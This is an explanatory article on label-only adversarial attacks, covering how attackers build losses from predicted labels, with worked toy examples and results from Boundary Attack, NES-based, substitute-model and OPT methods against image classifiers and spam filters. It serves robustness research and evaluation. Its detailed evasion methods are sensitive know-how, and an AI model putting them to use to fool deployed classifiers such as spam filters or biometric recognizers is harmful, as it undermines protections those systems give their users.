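# Label-only adversarial attacks and how they build loss functions from predicted labels

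## What a label-only attacker sees, and why a single label gives no slope

A label-only attack, also called a decision-based or hard-label attack, is a method for making a trained classifier err when the attacker can see only the class that the classifier assigns to each input. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, usually neural networks, which take a picture's pixel values and output one class from a fixed list. It is well documented that slight but specific changes to the pixels can make these networks mislabel a picture. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph "tiger cat" and then, after such a change, labels it "bus". The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation.

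An attacker who knows the network's internals can calculate which way to change each pixel. A single label isn't enough to calculate any of these directions, so a label-only attacker first has to build an objective from many labels.

### Scores, labels and levels of access

A network with $K$ classes computes $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, which *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) writes as

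$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The hard label is the class with the largest probability. It is also the class with the largest logit, because softmax applies an increasing function, the exponential, to each logit and divides every result by the same sum. Keeping only the label discards much of the information in the probabilities. For example, with two classes, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 produce the same label as probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

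The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by how much of this chain the attacker can observe. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and parameters and can therefore compute the gradient, the list of slopes showing how fast a score changes as each pixel changes. In a score-based attack, the attacker can only submit inputs, called queries, and read the confidence scores or logits. In a decision-based, or label-only, attack, the attacker also submits queries but receives only the predicted label. The label-only case is realistic. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* that commercial vision services and biometric recognizers often return only the top label.

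An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any class other than the original one, while a targeted attack needs one particular class. In the version of the targeted problem that Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) give in *GuidedRay*, the attacker starts with a correctly classified image, a target class $t$, a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the perturbation and a budget of $Q$ queries. The attacker also has at least one image that the classifier already labels $t$, which need not resemble the original. The goal is to find an image within $\epsilon$ of the original that the classifier labels $t$. Both *GuidedRay* and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) count a run as a failure if it finds no valid example within the budget. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker succeeds, so it is hard to interpret without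 knowing $\epsilon$ and $Q$.

A norm measures the size of the perturbation. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_0$ norm counts how many values changed. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, have 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, for a total of 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.56, spread evenly, changes each value by less than 3 of the 255 brightness steps.

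Targeted attacks need many more queries than untargeted ones. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, ran both kinds of their label-only attack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After 1,000 queries, the median $\ell_2$ distance from the original was 9.75 for the untargeted version and 71.99 for the targeted version.

### The margin and its sign

The same paper supplies the two functions that most of the later constructions rest on. Write $F_j(x)$ for the score of class $j$ at input $x$, and $c^\star$ for the original class. The margin is the score of the outcome the attacker wants minus the score of its strongest rival. For a targeted attack this gives

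$$S(x) = F_t(x) - \max_{j \neq t} F_j(x).$$

In an untargeted attack any class but the original will do, so the highest-scoring of the others counts as the wanted outcome and the original class is its rival:

$$S(x) = \max_{j \neq c^\star} F_j(x) - F_{c^\star}(x).$$

The attack has succeeded at $x$ exactly when $S(x) > 0$, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where $S(x) = 0$. A label-only attacker cannot observe $S$. What a query does reveal is

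$$\phi(x) = \operatorname{sign} S(x),$$

which equals 1 if $S(x) > 0$ and $-1$ otherwise. To compute it, the attacker compares the returned label with $c^\star$ or with $t$. Using logits or probabilities for $F$ changes the size of the margin but never its sign. On a problem with 1,000 classes a label can in principle carry almost ten bits of information, but only this one bit records whether the attack worked.

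A classifier with two inputs and two classes is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let the logit of the current class be 0 everywhere and the logit of the class the attacker wants be $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$. The margin is then

$$S(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad w = (3, 4), \quad b = -10.$$

The attacker starts at the origin, where the margin is $-10$ and the bit is $-1$. The boundary is the straight line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 10$. For a linear classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that reaches the boundary in closed form:

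$$r = -\frac{S(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w = \frac{10}{25}\,(3, 4) = (1.2,\ 1.6).$$

The smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation has length $|S(x)| / \|w\|_2 = 10/5 = 2$. The best perturbation under the $\ell_\infty$ norm moves both coordinates by the same amount, $|S(x)| / \|w\|_1 = 10/7$, or about 1.43, whereas the $\ell_2$ solution moves one of them by 1.6. The point (1.2, 1.6) lies on the line, where $\phi$ is still $-1$, so an attacker has to go slightly past it. DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2 percent, which here brings the margin to 0.2.

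All of these calculations use $w$ and $b$. The label-only attacker has neither.

### The usual loss, with scores and with labels

An attacker with scores typically minimizes a loss that falls as the margin rises. In the untargeted form that Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, give, with $y_0$ for the original label and $Z$ for the logits, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \max\Big\{ Z_{y_0}(x) - \max_{i \neq y_0} Z_i(x),\ -\kappa \Big\}.$$

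The first term is $-S(x)$. The constant $\kappa \geq 0$ bounds the loss from below, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing the margin beyond $\kappa$. For the targeted case, *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses differences of log-probabilities. These equal differences of logits, $\log p_j - \log p_t = z_j - z_t$, because the softmax denominator cancels. The paper uses the logarithm because one class tends to dominate the probabilities, as also happens in the toy classifier. At the origin, the desired class has a probability of about 0.000045. A step of length 0.1 straight toward the boundary raises it to about 0.000075, a change that rounding can easily hide, while the margin goes from $-10$ to $-9.5$.

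Scores let the attacker estimate a slope without any access to the network's internals. The procedure, zeroth-order optimization, evaluates the loss at two nearby points on either side of $x$ and divides the difference by the distance between them:

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(x + hv) - \mathcal{L}(x - hv)}{2h}.$$

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built a score-based attack, *ZOO*, on this formula. An input to Inception-v3, a large image network, has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so estimating the full gradient once takes 536,406 evaluations. That would take about five hours at the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's vision service allowed when Chen, Jordan and Wainwright wrote. ZOO instead updates a few coordinates at a time. Each pair of evaluations still returns a number that approximates the true slope.

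Now replace the scores with labels. Let $H(x)_i$ equal 1 if the classifier assigns $x$ to class $i$ and 0 otherwise, which gives a "one-hot" vector with a single 1 in it. Zhao and colleagues put this vector into the targeted loss and leave out the floor:

$$f(x) = \max_{j \neq t} H(x)_j - H(x)_t.$$

If the label is $t$, every other entry is 0 and $f(x) = 0 - 1 = -1$. If the label is anything else, one of the rival entries is 1 and $f(x) = 1 - 0 = 1$. No other value is possible, so $f(x) = -\phi(x)$. (Keeping the floor with $\kappa = 0$ would turn the two values into 0 and 1, which helps nobody.)

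This function is flat almost everywhere. In an ordinary network the scores vary continuously with the input, so if $S(x)$ is not zero, it keeps its sign throughout some small neighborhood of $x$. The loss is constant there, and its slope is zero in every direction. On the boundary the loss jumps and has no slope, but the boundary normally has one dimension fewer than the space around it, so a randomly chosen input lands on it with probability zero. A zero gradient also does not mean that the attacker has reached a minimum. At the origin of the toy problem, the gradient is zero even though the loss is 1, its worst value.

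Finite differences do not rescue the attacker. Here are five queries at distance 0.1 from the origin, the last of them in the best possible direction:

| Input | Margin $S$ | Bit $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | −9.7 | −1 |
| (−0.1, 0) | −10.3 | −1 |
| (0, 0.1) | −9.6 | −1 |
| (0, −0.1) | −10.4 | −1 |
| (0.06, 0.08) | −9.5 | −1 |

An attacker who can read the margins recovers $w$ from the first four rows: $(-9.7 + 10.3)/0.2 = 3$ and $(-9.6 + 10.4)/0.2 = 4$. The same calculations on the labels both give 0. More queries at this distance would not help, because a step of length 0.1 changes the margin by at most $0.1 \times \|w\|_2 = 0.5$, so every point at that distance has a margin between $-10.5$ and $-9.5$ and the same label. The label also stays the same for every other step shorter than 2.

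At the boundary, small steps do change the label, but the formula still gives the wrong slopes. At (1.2, 1.6), with $h = 0.1$, the labels on the two sides differ along both axes, and the estimated slope of the loss is $-2/0.2 = -10$ in each case. The true slopes of $-S$ are $-3$ and $-4$. The signs are right, but the sizes depend on $h$, and halving the step would turn both estimates into $-20$. Small steps therefore give no information far from the boundary and only the sign of each slope close to it. Large steps from the origin give only crude information, since a step of length 2.5 in a random direction crosses the line about one time in five.

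Cheng and colleagues conclude that minimizing the label version of the loss directly is a combinatorial search, which is practically hopeless in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels. Their conclusion applies only to this loss and doesn't rule out building a better one from the same labels.

### Why evaluators use label-only attacks

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge studied these attacks both for their realism and because a defense can stop gradient-based attacks without removing the adversarial examples. It can make the gradient useless without moving the decision boundary, for example by adding components that have no derivative, and so appear to work. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Brendel and colleagues blame easily blocked attacks for premature claims of robustness.

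A label-only attack is a useful check for gradient masking because it doesn't use the gradient. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for people who test defenses, recommends such attacks for this purpose. A white-box attacker has more information and should almost always do better, so a white-box attack that does worse than a label-only one is strong evidence of masking. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, is a masking defense that fails this check. On a distilled network for handwritten digits, with $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 86 percent of images with 1,000 queries and on 99 percent with 50,000.

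On a network trained on adversarial examples, the same attack had a success rate of 11.0 percent with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4 percent for a standard gradient attack. A weak gradient attack is a more likely explanation for this gap than masking, which the guide's rule would suggest, because the remaining accuracy of 87.58 percent was close to what the best white-box attacks leave on that network. The failure of a label-only attack also proves little, since, according to the guide, randomized models defeated most gradient-free attacks of its time.

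Some models have no usable gradient even for an attacker who knows every parameter. Gradient-boosted decision trees add up the outputs of many small trees, each of which sorts inputs by yes-or-no thresholds, so even their scores are step functions. Cheng and colleagues attacked such a model using only its labels and found adversarial examples with imperceptible perturbations within 30,000 queries.

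NIST names the number of queries as the main challenge for attacks without inside access, and says recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. That figure depends heavily on the task. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, their score-based attack needed 494 queries on average and their label-only attack needed 7,603. The ratio is only a rough guide to how many more queries an attack needs without scores, because the first count stops at the first success and the second at a set $\ell_2$ distance. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, their label-only count rose to 1.52 million.

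A single label gives no slope, but labels are still enough for an attack because an attacker can compute a real-valued quantity from many of them. The remaining questions are which quantity to compute and how many queries each value takes. Researchers have tried the average label under random noise, the distance to the boundary along a chosen direction, the sign of a slope, and the number of correct labels left in a batch of images.

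## 2005 to 2018: boundary search, random walks and labels averaged under noise

Before image networks became the usual target, the standard example was a spam filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, imagined a spammer who sends messages to a test account and notes which ones the filter blocks. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knows the filter completely. This spammer knows only which features it looks at, has one message that it blocks and one that it delivers, and wants the cheapest change that gets the spam through. The cost of a message $x$ is

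$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|,$$

where $x^a$ is the message the spammer would most like to send and $a_i > 0$ is the price of changing feature $i$ by one unit.

### Searching the boundary of a linear classifier

If a classifier is linear and its features are continuous, an attacker can recover its boundary from labels alone. Suppose a toy classifier has margin $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$, and the attacker knows that the origin is on one side of the boundary and (4, 4) is on the other. If the attacker changes the origin's coordinates to those of (4, 4) one at a time, the label must flip at some point. Here the first change flips it, because (4, 0) has a margin of 2. The points (0, 0) and (4, 0) differ only in $x_1$, so the weight of $x_1$ must be positive. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness.

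The attacker then bisects between the two points and finds the crossing at $x_1 = 10/3$. The attacker steps back by 1 to (7/3, 0), searches in the $x_2$ direction, and sees the label flip at $x_2 = 0.75$. So 0.75 units of $x_2$ make up for one unit of $x_1$, and $w_2/w_1 = 1/0.75 = 4/3$, which is the true ratio. The attacker cannot recover the overall scale of $w$ and $b$ from labels, since multiplying both by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, but the scale isn't needed to locate the boundary. The attacker can now compute the closest boundary point, (1.2, 1.6), using only labels.

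If all features cost the same to change under Lowd and Meek's cost function, the attacker does best by changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, here $x_2$. Raising it to 2.5 makes the total change 2.5, compared with 2.8 for (1.2, 1.6). Each query halves an interval, so the number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Lowd and Meek prove that a polynomial number of queries finds a change whose cost is within any chosen factor $1 + \epsilon$ of the minimum.

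Bisection fails when the features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a word occurs in an email. Lowd and Meek show that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is then NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. They instead search for a message that passes the filter and stays close to the desired spam, leaving most of the weights unknown. Their algorithm starts from a message that the filter delivers and undoes its differences from the desired spam one at a time, keeping each change if the message still gets through. It also tries to replace two differences with one. If all word changes count equally, the result has at most twice as many differences from the desired spam as the optimum.

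They tested this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median attack on a naive Bayes filter changed 23 words and took 261,000 queries. For a maximum entropy filter, the medians were 10 words and 119,000 queries. The attacks changed at most 50 percent more words than the optimum, well within the proven limit. These figures exclude the runs that never found a first sign witness, 16.3 percent for naive Bayes and 27.6 percent for maximum entropy.

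*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extended the result, without reconstructing the boundary, to classifiers for which one of the two classes fills a convex region. Deep networks don't have this property. Their boundaries curve, so weights measured at one point describe little of the boundary elsewhere. Even one local measurement would take almost 2.7 million queries for an Inception-v3 image, at ten queries for each of its 268,203 values.

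### A loss borrowed from a substitute network

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) took the gradient from a second network, called the substitute. The attacker queries the target for labels, trains the substitute on them, and attacks the substitute with full knowledge of its parameters. This gives the attacker an ordinary continuous loss with an exact gradient. But the loss measures the substitute's errors, so the attack works only if the resulting images also fool the target, an effect researchers call transfer.

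The choice of queries matters. When Papernot and colleagues queried images of Gaussian noise, the substitutes learned nothing useful. They therefore started with a small set $D_0$ of realistic images and enlarged it in rounds. If $y(x)$ is the label that the target returns for $x$, and $G_{y(x)}$ is the substitute's output for that class, each round adds one new image for every old one:

$$D_{\rho+1} = D_\rho \cup \big\{\, x + \lambda\, \operatorname{sign} \nabla_x G_{y(x)}(x) \;:\; x \in D_\rho \,\big\}.$$

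With $\lambda = 0.1$, every pixel moves by 0.1 in the direction that raises the current substitute's output. The attacker queries the target for labels on the new images and retrains the substitute. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six.

Their main target was a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted, and that returned only labels. The researchers trained one substitute starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, and another starting from 150 images in a standard test set. Neither was a good copy of the target, which classified 94.97 percent of digits correctly, while the substitutes classified 67.00 and 81.20 percent correctly. The target still misclassified 78.72 percent of the adversarial images made with the first substitute and 84.24 percent of those made with the second. The attack was untargeted and allowed a large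 change to each pixel, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Targeted attacks on large networks are much harder to transfer. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019), the best single local network transferred 0.2 percent of targeted examples on ImageNet, and a group of local networks transferred 3.4 percent. Those local networks were fully trained, which should make them better stand-ins than networks trained on a few thousand queried labels. The paper also describes substitute training as effective only for very small datasets.

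Papernot and colleagues found that their substitutes' gradients correlated with the target's, whereas Suya and colleagues found that the gradients of their substitutes and targets were almost perpendicular on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Training may explain the difference, because only Papernot's substitutes learned from the target's own labels. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) still presents the use of a substitute's gradients as the alternative to estimating the target's gradient numerically.

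### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original, and moves it toward the original while keeping the label wrong. Most earlier attacks start with the original image and alter it until the classifier assigns it to another class. The Boundary Attack uses no substitute model or gradient.

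1. For an untargeted attack, the attacker draws random pixel values until the classifier returns a wrong label. For a targeted attack, any image that gets the target label will do.
2. The attacker draws Gaussian noise, scales it to a set fraction of the current distance from the original, and projects the result onto the sphere around the original that passes through the current image. This is a sideways step: it changes the image but leaves the distance as it was. One query checks the label.
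3. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves a little way straight toward the original and queries again. The attacker keeps the new image if the label is still wrong, and otherwise goes back to the current image and draws new noise.
4. From time to time the attacker adjusts both step sizes. Where a flat boundary runs through the current image, about half of all sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably over that length and the step is too long. The attacker also shortens the inward step when it fails too often, and stops when it has shrunk to almost nothing.

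In the toy problem, the walk might begin at (4, 0), at distance 4 from the origin. A sideways step to (3.92, 0.8) has a margin of 4.96, so the attacker keeps it. The attacker rejects the opposite step, to (3.92, −0.8), because its margin is −1.44. Moving 10 percent inward from the kept point leads to (3.53, 0.72), which is still on the desired side and 3.6 from the origin. The walk slows down near (1.2, 1.6) because the circle around the origin only touches the line there, so nearly every sideways step lands on the wrong side.

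The attacker lowers the squared distance $\|x' - x\|_2^2$ between the altered image $x'$ and the original $x$, and can compute it exactly without a query. The label only determines whether each proposal is accepted. Lowd and Meek's word-swapping search works the same way, with the number of changed words in place of distance. The Boundary Attack is very flexible because any yes-or-no test of success can replace the label. It is also wasteful because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it discards rejected perturbations, even though each one shows which side of the boundary another point lies on.

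On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack's median squared distance was about a third larger than DeepFool's and less than half that of the Carlini-Wagner attack, another strong gradient method. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes, one per query, while DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward passes and Carlini-Wagner used 16,000 of each. Most of the 1.2 million passes go into the last refinements, and Brendel and colleagues stress that far fewer are enough to produce a perturbation that people can hardly see. They also ran the attack ten times on one image and reached two different minima, so the starting point affects which minimum the walk finds, but the two were similar in size.

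Chen and colleagues later measured the same attack on ImageNet at fixed query budgets. The median $\ell_2$ distance for untargeted attacks was 36.86 after 1,000 queries, 31.95 after 5,000 and 2.71 after 20,000, so the attack would have been of little use to an attacker limited to a few thousand queries. For targeted attacks, the median was still 40.92 after 20,000 queries.

Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial models from Clarifai, one that identifies brands and one that identifies celebrities, using only the name that each returned. A few perturbations were as small as those on ImageNet, with a mean squared size around $10^{-7}$, but most were between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$. Some of these larger perturbations added slight but noticeable noise.

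### Labels averaged under noise

At about the same time, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) built a score from labels in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. An image deep inside the target class should keep its label under a little noise, while an image near the edge should sometimes lose it. The share of noisy copies that keep the label can therefore replace the missing probability.

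They allow for services that return a ranked list of the $k$ most likely classes without scores. Let $\operatorname{rank}(t \mid x)$ be the position of the target class $t$ in the ranking for image $x$, with 1 for the top. The discretized score is

$$R(x) = k - \operatorname{rank}(t \mid x).$$

When the list has five labels and the target is third, $R = 2$. If the target moves up to second, $R$ rises to 3 even though the top label hasn't changed, so a longer list gives the attacker some early evidence of progress.

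This advantage disappears when only the top label is visible, so $k = 1$. If the target is on top, $R = 1 - 1 = 0$. If it isn't, the attacker can't know its rank and has to assign a fixed value, such as the next rank, 2, which gives $R = -1$. So $R(x) = H(x)_t - 1$, where $H$ is the one-hot vector from the label version of the loss. Like that loss, $R$ has two flat levels with a jump at the boundary.

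Ilyas and colleagues smooth it by taking the expected value under random noise:

$$\bar R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{U}[-\mu, \mu]}\big[R(x + \delta)\big].$$

(The original notation for this average is $S$; the notation $\bar R$ avoids confusion with the margin.) The noise $\delta$ adds to each pixel an independent value drawn uniformly from $[-\mu, \mu]$. For $k = 1$, $\bar R(x)$ is the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ gets the target label, minus 1. Unlike $R$, $\bar R$ changes continuously, because the noise covers a small cube around $x$, and the part of the cube inside the target region changes gradually as $x$ moves.

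The attacker can't compute the expectation exactly, but can estimate it from $m$ noisy copies, a procedure known as a Monte Carlo estimate:

$$\hat R(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} R(x + \mu \delta_i), \qquad \delta_i \sim \mathcal{U}[-1, 1].$$

Ilyas and colleagues use $\hat R$ as a proxy for the softmax probability of the target. The two quantities differ, and later researchers examined how closely they agree in trained networks.

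The remaining step is to get a gradient from values of $\hat R$. For this they use natural evolution strategies (NES), which maximize the average of a function $F$ over a cloud of points $\theta = x + \sigma u$, where $u$ is standard Gaussian noise. Moving $x$ moves the cloud, so the attacker can differentiate the cloud's density $\pi(\theta \mid x)$ and never has to differentiate $F$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}[F(\theta)] = \mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta)\, \nabla_x \log \pi(\theta \mid x)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[F(x + \sigma u)\, u\big].$$

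The last step follows because the log-density of a Gaussian is $-\|\theta - x\|_2^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and its slope in $x$ is $(\theta - x)/\sigma^2 = u/\sigma$. Using each noise vector together with its opposite makes the estimate less variable. With $n$ points in $n/2$ pairs and $\hat R$ in the place of $F$, the estimated gradient is

$$g = \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n/2} \Big[\hat R(x + \sigma u_i) - \hat R(x - \sigma u_i)\Big]\, u_i.$$

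Each bracket is the two-sided difference of zeroth-order optimization, taken along a random direction, and the sum weights each direction by its difference.

The attack starts from an image of the target class, clipped so that no value differs from the original image by more than 0.5. It then alternates between moving along $g$, to make the target label more robust, and tightening the limit, at first by 0.001 per round. If the image loses the target label, the attacker tries smaller moves. If these also fail, the attacker undoes the tightening and tightens by half as much from then on. The attack ends when the limit reaches 0.05 and the image still has the target label.

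Ilyas and colleagues tested three levels of access on Inception-v3, with random target classes and the same final limit of 0.05:

| What the attacker sees | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

Losing all scores multiplied the median number of queries by about 234. The attack in the middle row also starts from the target class and tightens the limit in the same way, but the label-only attack needed about 54 times as many queries. Nearly all of that increase is what one would expect from replacing each probability with 50 labels, since the label-only attack used $m = 50$ noisy copies for each value of the score. With an NES population of $n = 50$ points, one gradient took $50 \times 50 = 2{,}500$ queries.

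Making 2.7 million queries for a single image would take 25 hours at 1,800 requests a minute. It would cost about $6,500 at $2.40 per thousand predictions, the price Ilyas and colleagues quote for one commercial image classifier. Their attack on a commercial system, Google Cloud Vision, used the confidence scores that the service returned.

### Why the averaged score saturates

The toy problem shows how quickly the averaged score loses its value away from the boundary. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate makes the arithmetic easier than uniform noise. Only the part of the noise that points along $w$ matters, and that part is a single standard normal number. From a point at distance $r$ on the wrong side of the line, the label flips when this number exceeds $r$, so the flip probability is

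$$p(r) = \Phi(-r),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At the origin $r = 2$ and $p = 0.0228$. The gradient of this probability is about (0.032, 0.043), which has the correct ratio of 3 to 4. Averaging has thus produced a slope at a point where the plain label had none.

Measuring that slope is the difficulty. With 50 noisy queries at the origin, the attacker sees no flip at all about 32 percent of the time and concludes that the score is zero. To tell whether a step of 0.1 toward the line has helped, the attacker has to distinguish $p_1 = \Phi(-2)$ from $p_2 = \Phi(-1.9) = 0.0287$. If the difference has to equal two standard errors, the number of samples needed at each point is

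$$N = \frac{4\,\big[p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

This comes to about 5,600, and would on average produce 128 flips at one point and 162 at the other. The same step costs very different amounts at other distances:

| Distances compared | Flip probabilities | Samples per point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0 | 0.460 and 0.500 | 1,260 |
| 1 and 0.9 | 0.159 and 0.184 | 1,760 |
| 2 and 1.9 | 0.0228 and 0.0287 | 5,600 |
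| 3 and 2.9 | 0.00135 and 0.00187 | 48,000 |
| 4 and 3.9 | 0.000032 and 0.000048 | 1.18 million |

The margin changes by exactly 0.5 in every row, so an attacker with scores would find all five comparisons equally easy. An attacker with only labels has to compare two probabilities. The difference between them shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-r^2/2}$, but the random error in the counts shrinks only like the square root of that, so the number of samples needed grows roughly like $e^{r^2/2}$. It also grows on the far side of the line, where almost every noisy copy gets the desired label and the score levels off near its maximum.

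Increasing the noise reduces the number of samples needed, but only up to a point. With standard deviation $\sigma$, the flip probability is $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, and raising $\sigma$ to 2.5 cuts the number of samples in the last row of the table from 1.18 million to about 20,500. At distance 2, $\sigma = 1$ is already close to the best choice. Raising it to 1.25 saves only about a tenth of the samples, and raising it to 2 increases the number to about 7,200, because stronger noise also makes the difference the attacker is looking for harder to detect. Even with the best $\sigma$, the number of samples needed for a fixed step grows with the square of $r$.

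Images leave less room for this remedy. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 55 and would bury the picture. If the attacker limits the length of the noise to $\delta$, very little of it points toward the boundary, since a random direction in $d$ dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. For a boundary that is nearly flat over this length, Chen and colleagues use the bound

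$$P(\text{flip}) \leq \frac{2}{c}\, e^{-c^2/2}, \qquad c = \frac{\sqrt{d - 2}\; r}{\delta}.$$

On a CIFAR-10 image, noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary gives $c = 5.5$ and flips the label less than once in ten million tries.

With the settings that Ilyas and colleagues chose, the averaged score is informative only very close to the boundary. Uniform noise of at most 0.001 per value has a standard deviation of about 0.0006 along any one direction, and the NES steps add 0.001. Where the boundary is nearly flat, the labels vary only within a few thousandths of it in $\ell_2$ distance. By comparison, changing every value of an Inception-v3 image by one brightness step moves it by about 2. The score would have been useless at the original image, and it became informative only because the shrinking limit kept the attacked image close to the boundary. Bisecting along a fixed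 direction measures the distance to the boundary from much farther away, and with far fewer labels.

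## 2018: distance to the decision boundary as a loss

The attack that Cheng and colleagues published in 2018, which later papers call OPT, searches over directions instead of images. For each direction $\theta$ leading away from the original image $x_0$, the attacker measures how far one has to go before the label changes in the desired way. With $\phi$ again for the bit that shows whether the attack has succeeded, this distance is

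$$g(\theta) = \inf\Big\{\lambda > 0 : \phi\Big(x_0 + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}\Big) = 1\Big\}.$$

The infimum, $\inf$, is the distance at which the successful points begin. If no point along the ray succeeds, $g(\theta)$ is infinite. The length of $\theta$ doesn't affect $g$, so $g(2\theta) = g(\theta)$. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest $g$ and moves slightly farther than that distance along it to cross the boundary.

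In the toy classifier with margin $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$, starting from the origin, the margin reaches zero at

$$g(\theta) = \frac{10\,\|\theta\|_2}{3\theta_1 + 4\theta_2}$$

whenever the denominator is positive. The distance is 3.33 along (1, 0), 2.5 along (0, 1) and 2 along (0.6, 0.8), which is the shortest possible. Single and averaged labels gave little or no information this far from the boundary, but $g$ already differs clearly between directions.

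### Measuring the distance

The attacker can measure $g$ by querying labels, but can't compute it from a formula. The first measurement starts with a coarse search, in which the attacker queries points at equal intervals along the ray until the label changes. The attacker then runs a binary search within the last interval, as in Lowd and Meek's attack.

Along (1, 0) in the toy problem, with a coarse step of 1, the label changes at the fourth query, so the boundary lies between 3 and 4. Ten more queries each halve this interval, reducing its width to $1/2^{10} = 1/1{,}024$. After 14 queries, the attacker therefore knows the distance, 3.333, to within 0.001. Each further query halves the remaining error, whereas halving the error by averaging labels under noise requires quadrupling the number of queries.

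Later measurements take fewer queries because the direction changes only slightly. The attacker starts at the previous distance and moves outward or inward by 1 percent at a time until the label changes, then bisects. If the direction turns from (1, 0) to (1, 0.005), the distance falls from 3.333 to 3.311. Two queries place the new distance within an interval about 0.033 wide, and six more narrow the interval to less than 0.001.

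### Following the slope of $g$

With values of $g$ available, any zeroth-order method can minimize it. Cheng and colleagues chose the randomized gradient-free method, which found smaller perturbations in their tests than changing one coordinate at a time. The attacker draws a Gaussian vector $u$, measures $g$ at $\theta$ and at a slightly turned direction, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\, u, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \hat g,$$

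where $\beta = 0.005$ and $\eta$ is the step size. As in the attack of Ilyas and colleagues, the attacker weights each random direction by the slope measured along it, and the average over many draws approximates the gradient.

At (1, 0) in the toy problem, the true gradient is (0, −4.44). The measurement above estimates its second coordinate as $(3.3113 - 3.3333)/0.005 = -4.41$. An error of 0.001 in the difference would shift this estimate by 0.2, so the distances must be precise. A gradient descent step with $\eta = 0.3$ and the true gradient leads to (1, 1.33), which points in the optimal direction, (0.6, 0.8).

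Images are much harder, since in 3,072 dimensions an estimate from one draw is mostly noise. Cheng and colleagues average 20 draws, but the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is still only about 0.08. They choose the step size by trial at each iteration and start from the best of 100 random directions.

Adding draws helps most when there are few to begin with. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Cheng and colleagues got an average $\ell_2$ distance of 2.05 with one draw per step, 1.055 with five and 1.011 with 20. The attack used about twice as many queries with 20 draws as with five.

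*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports that computing each value of $g$ takes tens of queries. Estimating a gradient from 20 draws therefore takes several hundred queries, compared with 2,500 for the attack that Ilyas and colleagues built on averaged labels.

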